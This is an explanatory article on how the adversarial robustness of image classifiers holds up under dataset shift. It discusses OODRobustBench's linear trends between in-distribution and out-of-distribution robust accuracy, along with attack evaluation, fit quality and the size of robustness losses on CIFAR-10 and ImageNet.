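# Adversarial robustness under distribution shift and the linear trend in robust accuracy

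## What do robust accuracy, distribution shift and the linear trend mean?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers judge it by its accuracy on test images not used in training. This accuracy can overstate how well the classifier works in use, for two reasons. An attacker may alter the images on purpose, and changes too small for a person to notice are often enough to produce a wrong answer. The images may also differ from the test images because of fog, a different camera or a different source. Researchers who study adversarial robustness under distribution shift measure how often a classifier still gives the right answer when the images differ in kind from the training images and an attacker has also altered them.

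Researchers have mostly studied adversarial attacks and distribution shift separately. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest evaluation of the two together, covering 706 models. It found that accuracy under attack on shifted images rises almost linearly with accuracy under attack on the original test images, but is far lower. Almost all of this research uses two labelled image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has tiny images in ten classes, such as airplane and horse, while ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

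### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition, which starts from an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, a distance measure d and a limit ε. A second image z is an adversarial example for x if d(x, z) ≤ ε, z is still a valid image, and the classifier's highest-scoring class for z is not c. The set of images within the limit is called the threat model, and a robustness figure means little unless the threat model is specified.

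The size of an attacker's change to an image is usually measured with one of two distances, ℓ∞ or ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, so its limit applies to all the changes combined, and the attacker may concentrate them in a few pixels or spread them thinly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The customary limits come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models: 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) on ImageNet. Li and colleagues adopt the same values, which are small enough that the image's true class should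 stay the same. On the leaderboard, the attacker also has full knowledge of the model.

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ so that the average loss L, a measure of how wrong its answers are, becomes small on the training images. Adversarial training replaces each image by the worst version of it that the threat model permits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two layers:

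min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label, S is the set of permitted perturbations and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. No efficient method solves the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random perturbation in S, works out which direction raises the loss for each colour value, and takes a small step that way. If the step leaves S, PGD moves back to the nearest point in S before taking the next step. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on the 0–255 scale, and computed new perturbations for every batch of images.

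*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports CIFAR-10 experiments in which an ordinarily trained network classified 92.2% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 0% of them under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 41.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.6%.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the threat model. Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size (the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network), so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The attack may miss adversarial examples for some of these images, so the count is an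 upper bound, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy, 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Attacks can also fail outright. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss, and this gradient shrinks toward zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on the right class. Multiplying a network's raw scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it can make the gradient round to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made the assessment much more accurate.

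Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. When Croce and Hein applied the suite to more than 50 models from 35 papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the published one in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference exceeded 10 points. AutoAttack is now the usual way to measure robust accuracy, but it is slow. Testing a single model on the original images and on 79 shifted sets takes 80 runs, so Li and colleagues use MM5, an attack about 32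 times faster. Its results differ from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average on the original test sets, and the two also agreed closely when ten models were checked on shifted images.

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy on the same images. The attacker is free to leave a picture alone, so an image that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure under attack too. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, express this as a sum: robust error equals ordinary error plus boundary error. The boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie so close to its decision boundary that a permitted change carries them across. In terms of accuracy,

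robust accuracy = clean accuracy − boundary error.

For the network with 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy, the boundary error is 41.5%. The identity holds on any set of images, so if snow in the images lowers a model's clean accuracy to 60%, its robust accuracy on those images is at most 60%, however well it resists attacks.

### The shifted test sets

Test images are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the training images. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they show the same classes but come from another source or appear under different conditions. This change in the images is called a dataset shift. Li and colleagues use the following datasets.

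| Test set | Stands in for | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 new pictures from the same source, the Tiny Images collection |
| CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-10 | A second new collection from that source; 2,000 test pictures |
| CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10 size |
| CIFAR10-R | CIFAR-10 | Artistic renditions shrunk to CIFAR-10 size; eight of the ten classes |
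| ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet | 10,000 newly collected photographs, all 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet | Photographs that a group of ResNet-50 networks, a common design, tended to misclassify; 200 classes |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet | Artistic renditions of the objects; 200 classes |
| ObjectNet | ImageNet | Photographs with randomised background, rotation and viewpoint; 104 shared classes |
| 15 corruptions, each at five severities | Both | The original test pictures with computed damage: noise (Gaussian, impulse, shot), blur (motion, defocus, glass, zoom), weather (fog, snow, frost) or digital changes (brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression) |

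The first eight rows are natural shifts, and the last is a family of corruption shifts with 75 test sets for each of the two collections. To get the overall score for dataset shift, Li and colleagues average the corrupted sets and the natural sets separately, then take the mean of the two averages. The four natural sets together therefore count as much as the 75 corrupted ones.

A corruption such as fog differs from an attack because it is applied to every picture without regard to the model. Accuracy on foggy pictures is therefore an average-case measure, while robust accuracy is a worst-case one. To measure robust accuracy under fog, the fog is added first, and the attacker then searches within ε of the foggy picture. The "A" in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", but the dataset consists of unaltered photographs that happen to be hard to classify.

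The attack can change as well. In a threat shift, the images stay ID but the threat model differs from the one used in training. A network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255 may face ℓ∞ perturbations of size 12/255, an ℓ2 attack, or an attack that changes the image's colours or bends its shapes.

### Accuracy on the line

The idea of a linear trend comes from work on unattacked images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks, each on an ID and an OOD test set. They plotted each model as a dot, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. For many shifts, the dots fell close to a straight line below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. Older theory only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be,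 so the dots could have scattered anywhere within that limit.

The line fits the results for some shifts very closely. R², the share of the variation in OOD performance that the line explains, was 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1, 0.996 for ImageNet-V2, 0.991 for CINIC-10 and 0.990 for foggy CIFAR-10 images. The trend also held beyond the standard benchmarks, with an R² of 0.984 for satellite images taken some years after the training images. Changing a network's size, the length of its training or the number of training images (down to 1% of CIFAR-10) moved the network along the same line.

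The linear fit was worse for other shifts. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance in that two-class task, to 95%. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real CIFAR-10 images, which agrees with Miller and colleagues' simple Gaussian theory of the linear trend.

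Miller and colleagues fit these lines after converting every accuracy to a probit scale, which applies the inverse of the normal distribution function. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so a rise from 84.1% to 97.7% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 84.1%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in raw percentages can hold only over a limited range. The probit scale removes this limit by stretching the ends, and the points do lie closer to a line on it. A straight line on the probit scale becomes a curve in raw percentages. For example, on a hypothetical line with slope 1 and offset −0.5, ID accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% correspond to OOD accuracies of 30.9%, 69.1% and 93.3%, so the loss shrinks from 19 points to 4.

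Li and colleagues, by contrast, fit their lines to raw percentages, which makes their slopes easier to interpret. A slope of 0.5 means that OOD robust accuracy rises by half a point for each additional point of ID robust accuracy. But their R² values are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

Miller and colleagues name attacks as an exception to the linear trend. When the shift is the attack itself, models do not fall on a common line if clean accuracy is plotted against accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. Ordinarily trained models have almost no robustness whatever their clean accuracy, while several special training methods provide a fair amount. This leaves open whether the trend holds in *OODRobustBench*, where both axes show robust accuracy under the same attack and only the images differ.

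### Distance from the line

Once there is a line, a model's height above or below it becomes a measure in its own right. Li and colleagues write it as

R′(f) = R_ood(f) − β(R_id(f)),

where f is the model, R_id and R_ood are its scores on the two test sets, and β is the line fitted to a group of models. With clean accuracy in both places, R′ is the model's effective robustness, a term that Miller and colleagues credit to earlier work by Taori and others. With robust accuracy in both places it is adversarial effective robustness, or AER.

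Suppose the fitted line is β(x) = 0.6x + 1. A model with 60% ID robust accuracy should then reach 0.6 × 60 + 1 = 37% on the shifted images. If it reaches 40%, its AER is +3 points. A weaker model with 45% on the original images and 33% on the shifted ones has an AER of +5 points, because the line predicts 28%. The first model is still the better choice for classifying shifted images under attack. Li and colleagues also warn that a model with a high AER can have low robust accuracy. AER also depends on which models were used to fit the line. For clean accuracy, Miller and colleagues point out that replacing a random share of a model's answers with guesses moves it above a probit line but lowers its accuracy on both test sets.

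### Why the clean trend does not settle the robust one

A linear trend between clean accuracy on the original images and clean accuracy on shifted images does not imply a similar trend in robust accuracy. By the identity above, robust accuracy on shifted images equals clean accuracy on those images minus boundary error on them, and the trend predicts only the clean accuracy. The boundary error could still be anywhere from zero to the full clean accuracy.

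Training choices greatly affect robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, uses a loss with one term for accuracy and another that penalises a network for giving different outputs for an image and its perturbed version. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with ten different weights on the second term. Between the lowest and highest weights, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7% while robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. Across the ten settings, higher clean accuracy always came with lower robust accuracy.

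Tsipras and colleagues proved that a conflict between clean and robust accuracy can come from the data themselves. In their artificial task, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each shifted towards it by a tiny amount η on average. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy, so a classifier built for clean accuracy relies on them. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η can reverse these shifts, so that the weak features indicate the wrong label. A classifier that uses only the strong feature still has 95% accuracy under this attack. More generally, if the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

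Li and colleagues base their argument on this trade-off, but their statement that accuracy and robustness usually go in opposite directions is too strong for published models. The top CIFAR-10 model on their own leaderboard has 93.2% clean and 70.7% robust accuracy, while a much lower-ranked one has 83.3% and 43.3%. Croce and colleagues also observed that extra training data eases the conflict. Still, their argument requires only that models with similar clean accuracy can differ widely in robust accuracy, and some do. One CIFAR-10 model in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues has 95.3% clean and 0% robust accuracy, while another, on the leaderboard of Li and colleagues, has 95.2% and 69.5%. A linear trend based on clean accuracy would place these two models at practically the same point.

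## Does robust accuracy on shifted images follow robust accuracy on the original test set?

The first evidence that robust accuracy on shifted images follows robust accuracy on the original test set came with the RobustBench leaderboard. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the original CIFAR-10 test set and three shifted versions (CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 and the computed corruptions of CIFAR-10-C), attacking each network under the threat model it was trained against. They tested 39 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 17 trained against ℓ2 attacks. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher robust accuracy on the shifted images too. Croce and colleagues called this "a clear positive correlation" but did not report a slope or R².

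These networks were too similar to show whether the trend holds in general. All were variants of ResNet or WideResNet, a ResNet with wider layers. The best ones all used some form of PGD adversarial training, improved by extra data, early stopping or weight averaging. Networks this similar differ mainly in how far their developers have taken the same method. A larger network or more training images will probably raise robust accuracy on every set of similar images, so the points would fall on a line even if other kinds of network did not fall on it. Miller and colleagues had already seen this pattern with clean accuracy.

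The leaderboard's entry rules narrowed the collection further. Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, give random answers, or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. Their plots also include an ordinarily trained network with 0% robust accuracy. Its point in the bottom-left corner strengthens the correlation but doesn't show how robust networks compare with each other. Li and colleagues write in the FAQ on the OODRobustBench website that a linear trend in such a narrow setting is unsurprising and not a reliable basis for prediction.

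A correlation also doesn't determine how much robustness a model keeps under a shift. Croce and colleagues concluded that robustness "is maintained under the distribution shifts", while Li and colleagues describe a severe loss. Both can be right, because models can keep the same ranking even if a shift lowers all their scores.

### The 706 models

Li and colleagues collected models that differ much more in design and training. They analyse the three large groups separately.

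| Trained on | Trained to withstand | Models | Of these, from RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255 | 396 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 attacks, 0.5 | 239 | 19 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ attacks, 4/255 | 56 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacks not limited by ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance | 10 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Corruptions | 5 | – |

They took 103 models from RobustBench and 84 from other published work, and trained the remaining 519 themselves, all on CIFAR-10. They used 20 network designs for their own models, including VGG, DenseNet, Inception, MobileNet and several sizes of ResNet. For each design, they trained eight networks with PGD adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks, one for every combination of two batch sizes, two learning rates and two strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They then used the best combination to train seven more networks, three with TRADES at different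 weights on its robustness term and four with a modified loss called SCORE, combined with PGD training or TRADES. They trained the ℓ2 networks the same way, but with a single learning rate.

Some of these networks performed poorly, so Li and colleagues dropped every model whose clean and robust accuracy added up to less than 110%, which left 557 models. This rule would exclude a network with 78% clean and 30% robust accuracy, for example.

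The collection is less varied than one might expect of 706 models. Nearly three quarters of them come from one team's training plan, and all 20 designs in that plan are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, appear only among the published models. So the objection to the RobustBench collection partly applies here too, especially to the ℓ2 group, where the team trained about 220 of the 239 models itself.

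Two results weaken the objection. When Li and colleagues excluded their own models and refitted the lines, R² for all dataset shifts together was 0.97 for the ℓ∞ models and 0.99 for the ℓ2 models, although the fit became much worse for some individual corruptions. The second result is an overall R² of 0.96 for the ImageNet group, which contains only published models, including ResNets, newer convolutional networks (ConvNeXt) and several kinds of transformer.

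### Attacking the shifted images

Li and colleagues ran 86 evaluations per model: one on the original test images, 79 on the shifted sets, and six on the original images with attacks not used in that model's training. Across 706 models, this comes to about 60,700 evaluations. The six evaluations with new attacks test threat shifts and are excluded from the linear fits below. The other 80 use the threat model from training.

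To save time, the evaluation used at most 10,000 images from each CIFAR-10 variant and at most 5,000 from each ImageNet variant. The overall score gives equal weight to the natural sets as a group and the corrupted sets as a group, so a result on artistic renditions affects it almost 19 times as much as a result on fog at one severity.

A weak attack could produce a clear linear trend from networks that are not robust at all. If an attack often failed on certain networks because of their gradients, it would overestimate their robust accuracy on both the original and the shifted images, which would move their points on the plot up and to the right.

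The checks on MM5 suggest that errors in the attack did not create the trend. Li and colleagues compared MM5 with AutoAttack on all the public RobustBench models in their three main groups, and the gap was generally below 0.5 points. For the two exceptions, they used a stronger version of the attack, which came close to AutoAttack's result. Errors of this size are far too small to create a trend that runs from about 20% to 70% robust accuracy. MM5 and AutoAttack could still share a weakness that these checks would miss, but the same is true of the attacks behind almost every published robustness figure.

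### The fitted lines

For the CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the dots lie very close to straight lines. In the table, slope and intercept describe the formula

OOD robust accuracy = slope × ID robust accuracy + intercept,

with both accuracies in percent.

| Shifted images (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ models) | Slope | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.82 | −8.59 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.88 | −9.13 | 0.99 |
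| CINIC-10 | 0.61 | −2.90 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR10-R | 0.25 | −4.60 | 0.93 |
| Average of the four natural sets | 0.64 | −6.30 | 0.99 |
| Average of the 75 corrupted sets | 0.79 | −4.16 | 0.98 |
| All dataset shifts | 0.71 | −5.23 | 0.99 |

A 10-point increase in robust accuracy on the original test set comes with an increase of about 7 points on shifted images. For single corruptions, the slope of this trend ranges from 0.39 for contrast to 0.98 for brightness, with fog at 0.49.

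Each average line in the table is the mean of the separate lines it covers, because a least-squares line for the mean of several scores is the mean of the lines for those scores, as long as the models are the same. The four natural slopes average 0.64 and their intercepts average −6.30, as in the table. The overall line lies halfway between the natural and corruption lines because the two kinds of shift get equal weight. A benchmark with more renditions or more fog would have a flatter overall line.

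The line for the ℓ2 models is steeper and has a lower intercept, with slope 0.83, intercept −11.27 and R² 0.98. Their slope is 0.68 for natural shifts and 0.97 for corruptions. On ImageNet, R² is 0.98 for the natural sets together and 0.93 for the corruptions. The slope is 0.82 for ImageNet-V2, 0.57 for ImageNet-R, 0.30 for ObjectNet and 0.02 for ImageNet-A. These slopes average 0.43, so each additional point of robust accuracy on the original ImageNet test set corresponds to an average gain of less than half a point on the natural sets.

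### How close the fit is

R² compares the scatter around the line with the scatter around the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a model's robust accuracy on the shifted images, ŷ is the value on the line for that model, ȳ is the average of y over all models, and the sums run over the models. If R² is 0.99, the standard deviation around the line is a tenth of the original standard deviation, because the square root of 1 − 0.99 is 0.1. For impulse noise, R² is 0.81, so the standard deviation around the line is 44% of the original.

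Robustness can carry over poorly even when R² is high. The line for CIFAR10-R has an R² of 0.93, but models gain only a quarter of a point of robust accuracy on CIFAR10-R for each point they gain on the original test set.

R² also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose the typical distance from the line is 0.7 points. If OOD robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 7 points across the models, R² is 0.99. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, R² falls to 0.88, although the line is just as accurate. A collection with many mediocre networks and a few excellent ones will therefore tend to have a high R², so one should also look at the distances in points.

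Averaging has a similar effect. A network may do unusually badly under one corruption and unusually well under another, and these deviations partly cancel in the mean over 15 corruptions. The corruption average therefore reaches 0.98, compared with 0.81 for impulse noise and 0.86 for Gaussian noise. The overall line summarizes a model's average performance well but is less reliable for any particular condition.

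A gentle curve can also give an R² of 0.99 within the range of the data, so a high R² does not prove that the relation is straight. The relation must bend somewhere below that range, because the overall line has an intercept of −5.23. It therefore predicts a robust accuracy of about −5% on shifted images for a model with 0% on the original images, which is impossible. The line describes models with roughly 20% to 70% ID robust accuracy, and using it outside that range needs a separate argument.

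The top CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has 70.7% robust accuracy on the original images. For this model, the line for natural shifts gives 0.64 × 70.7 − 6.30 = 38.9%, and the line for corruptions gives 0.79 × 70.7 − 4.16 = 51.7%. Their average is 45.3%, which is 0.9 points above the measured value of 44.4%. The next table repeats this calculation for five more models from the same benchmark. Each entry gives the training method and the network, and the two numbers for a WideResNet are its depth and width.

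| Model | ID robust accuracy | OOD, from the lines | OOD, measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7 | 45.3 | 44.4 | −0.9 |
| DDPM, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.2 | 42.1 | 42.7 | +0.6 |
| HAT, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.9 | 38.3 | 35.1 | −3.2 |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.6 | 32.4 | 31.6 | −0.8 |
| Adversarial training, vision transformer (ViT-B) | 47.0 | 28.4 | 28.9 | +0.5 |
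| FBF (a fast method), ResNet-18 | 43.3 | 25.7 | 25.3 | −0.4 |

Five of the six lie within a point of the line, including the transformer, which is very different from most networks in the collection. The exception is HAT, whose robustness collapses when noise is added to the images.

The models belong to the collection that Li and colleagues used for the fit, so these are not forecasts. Still, the top model classifies 76.0% of the shifted images correctly without an attack, so its robust accuracy on them could have been anything from 0% to 76.0%. Its robust accuracy on the original test set is enough to narrow that range to about a point.

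That is precise enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to rank models with similar scores. The DDPM model in the table has 66.2% ID robust accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy on shifted images. Another leaderboard model, trained with a method called DKL, scores higher on ID images, at 67.7%, but slightly lower on shifted images, at 42.4%. Anyone choosing between two such models for use on shifted images should test both on such images.

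### Clean accuracy as a predictor

The OOD clean accuracy of adversarially trained models also rises linearly with their ID clean accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group, the line has a slope of 0.94, an intercept of −12.25 and an R² of 0.99. The linear trend in robust accuracy might exist only because better networks do better on every measure. To test this, Li and colleagues fitted lines predicting OOD robust accuracy from ID clean accuracy, and OOD clean accuracy from ID robust accuracy.

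| R² for all dataset shifts | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID robust → OOD robust | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| ID clean → OOD clean | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| ID clean → OOD robust | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| ID robust → OOD clean | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy on the original images barely predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones. For the ℓ∞ models, R² is at most 0.24 for any single shift. On the leaderboard, a network trained with DyART has 93.6% clean accuracy, almost five points more than the DDPM model's 88.7%, but it scores 39.6% on shifted images under attack, three points less than the DDPM model. Clean and robust accuracy therefore follow separate trends on CIFAR-10, and a developer who wants to know about robustness under shift has to measure robustness.

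The filter may exaggerate this separation somewhat. Li and colleagues removed the models whose clean and robust accuracy are both low, which are models where the two measures agree. The remaining models include many that make up for a low score on one measure with a high score on the other. The cross-measure R² would probably be higher with all 706 models, but I would not expect this to change the conclusion, because 0.12 and 0.99 are so far apart.

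On ImageNet, however, clean accuracy predicts OOD robust accuracy fairly well, probably because clean and robust accuracy rise together among the published ImageNet models. A ResNet-50 in the collection has 65.0% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy, while the best transformer has 78.9% and 59.8%. ID robust accuracy is still the better predictor, with 0.96 against 0.75 for clean accuracy, but one could not tell from the ImageNet results alone that the two trends are distinct.

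### Adversarial training and the clean trend under noise

Li and colleagues also found that clean accuracy follows a line more closely after adversarial training, at least for most corruptions. They set their own fits beside the earlier ones by Miller and colleagues for ordinarily trained models. These are the R² values for some of the corruptions on CIFAR-10, with the ℓ∞ group representing adversarial training:

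| Corruption | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Shot noise | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Impulse noise | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Glass blur | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| JPEG compression | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Fog | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Contrast | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

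The rise is large under Gaussian and shot noise, and Li and colleagues attribute it to how adversarial training affects accuracy on corrupted images. Noise greatly reduces the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, and some lose much more than others, so two networks with the same clean accuracy on the original images can have very different accuracy on the noisy ones. Adversarially trained networks lose less accuracy, so they have less room to differ. This explanation is plausible for noise but incomplete, since the clean trend is looser after adversarial training for fog and contrast.

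The comparison mixes two scales, probit for the earlier fits and raw percentages for the new ones. This probably doesn't account for the rise, since the probit scale should favour the ordinarily trained models. It seems more serious to me that Miller and colleagues tested a much wider range of models, which can be expected to scatter more. Their paper also reports an R² of 0.44 for an experiment with Gaussian noise, well above the zero in this table, so the size of the improvement depends on which experiment is used as the baseline. A fair test would fit ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same networks on the same scale.

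The linear trend in robust accuracy can hold even where the trend in clean accuracy is weak. Under impulse noise, clean accuracy on the original images poorly predicts clean accuracy on the noisy ones, but R² for robust accuracy in the table is still 0.81.

### The age of the evidence

The benchmark's models date from 2023 or earlier. Li and colleagues first released their paper in October 2023, and it appeared at ICML in 2024. The lines therefore describe the adversarial training methods of that period. Testing whether newer models fall on the same lines would require running the same 80 evaluations on them.

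A study can test classifiers on both corrupted images and adversarial attacks without measuring robust accuracy on shifted images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), for example, compares ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers of medical images. It reports their average accuracy on corrupted images from the MedMNIST-C collection and, in a separate experiment, their accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Neither experiment combines corruption with attack.

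## How much robustness is lost under shift, and where does the loss come from?

Li and colleagues report that dataset shift lowers robust accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models and 27 points for the ImageNet models. These are absolute drops, although the paper prints them with a percent sign. A model that drops from 50% to 32% has lost 18 points, which is 36% of its robust accuracy.

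The average model's ID robust accuracy differs across the three groups. It can be calculated from each group's fitted line, because a least-squares line always passes through the average of its points. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group, the loss along the line is 0.29 × ID robust accuracy + 5.23, which equals the group's average loss of 18 points at an ID robust accuracy of about 44%. The same calculation gives about 51% for the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 group and about 42% for ImageNet, whose fitted line has a slope of 0.49 and an intercept of −5.77. The average CIFAR-10 model therefore keeps about three fifths of its robust accuracy under shift, whichever attack it was trained against, while the average ImageNet model keeps little more than a third.

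### Mild and severe shifts

The average losses don't show how much the loss differs between shifts. Li and colleagues report the CIFAR-10 losses for noise, fog and contrast. The other figures in this table come from their fitted lines, at each group's average ID robust accuracy.

| Corruption | Loss on CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞), points | Loss on ImageNet (ℓ∞), points |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4 | 8 |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 8 |
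| Pixelation | 6 | 16 |
| Shot noise | 8 | 26 |
| Gaussian noise | 9 | 25 |
| Impulse noise | 12 | 31 |
| Fog | 30 | 40 |
| Contrast | 32 | 39 |

Under natural shifts, the average loss in robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 models ranges from 14 points on CIFAR-10.2 to 38 on CIFAR10-R, which contains artistic renditions. For ImageNet models, it ranges from 12 points on ImageNet-V2 to 41 on ImageNet-A. The comparisons for CIFAR10-R and ImageNet-A are not exact because these datasets lack some of the classes included in the in-distribution figure.

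The average ImageNet model has 42% robust accuracy on the original images and loses 40 points in fog, which leaves it with almost none. The slope of the linear fit for fog is about 0.1, so ten more points of robust accuracy on the original images come with only about one more point on foggy ones. The most robust ImageNet model in the benchmark, a large transformer called Swin-L, has 59.8% robust accuracy on the original images, but the fit predicts less than 4% in fog.

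### Do better models lose more?

Li and colleagues observe that the more robust a model is on the original images, the more robustness it loses under shift. They conclude that improving in-distribution robustness brings only "diminishing returns" on shifted data. Their example is the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where the top model loses 30 points and the bottom one 18. But these figures also include threat shifts, meaning attacks the models were not trained against. Under dataset shift alone, the top model loses 26.3 points and the bottom one 18.0.

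The top model still loses more, as it must on any line with a slope below 1. Along such a line,

discount = (1 − slope) × ID robust accuracy − intercept.

A slope of 0.71 means that OOD robust accuracy rises by 0.71 points for each additional point of ID robust accuracy, so the gap between the two widens by 0.29 points.

Between the weakest and the strongest CIFAR-10 model, ID robust accuracy rises by 27.4 points and OOD robust accuracy by 19.1, or 0.70 OOD points per ID point. On a straight line, this return is low but constant. If returns were diminishing, each further ID point would add less OOD robust accuracy than the one before, and the dots would flatten out towards the top.

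The very best CIFAR-10 models show a hint of flattening. From the DDPM model to the BDM model at the top of the leaderboard, the gain is only 0.4 points per point, but the two models come from different training methods. Between two BDM models of different sizes, the gain is 0.6. On ImageNet, the returns seem to increase if anything, from 0.42 points per point between ResNet-50 and the larger ResNet-152 to 0.58 between ResNet-152 and Swin-L. These are too few models to establish a curve in either direction, and the data as a whole fit constant returns well.

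Retention, the share of robust accuracy that a model keeps, actually improves:

| Model | ID robust accuracy | OOD robust accuracy | Discount, points | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FBF, ResNet-18 | 43.3% | 25.3% | 18.0 | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, BDM, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 26.3 | 63% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.0% | 9.2% | 22.8 | 29% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.8% | 23.6% | 36.2 | 39% |

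This too follows from the line. Dividing its formula by ID robust accuracy gives

retention = slope + intercept / ID robust accuracy.

The overall lines have negative intercepts, so retention rises towards the slope as ID robust accuracy increases. The lines for noise on CIFAR-10 have positive intercepts, so retention falls instead. Under Gaussian noise, the line gives a retention of 78% for a model with 43.3% ID robust accuracy and 74% for one with 70.7%, although a few models influence this fit because their drops under noise are abnormally large.

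If we count failures instead of successes, the better model again looks worse. The share of images that the BDM model gets wrong under attack nearly doubles, from 29.3% to 55.6%. For the FBF model, the share rises by only about a third, from 56.7% to 74.7%, because that model was already failing on most images.

### Choosing a measure

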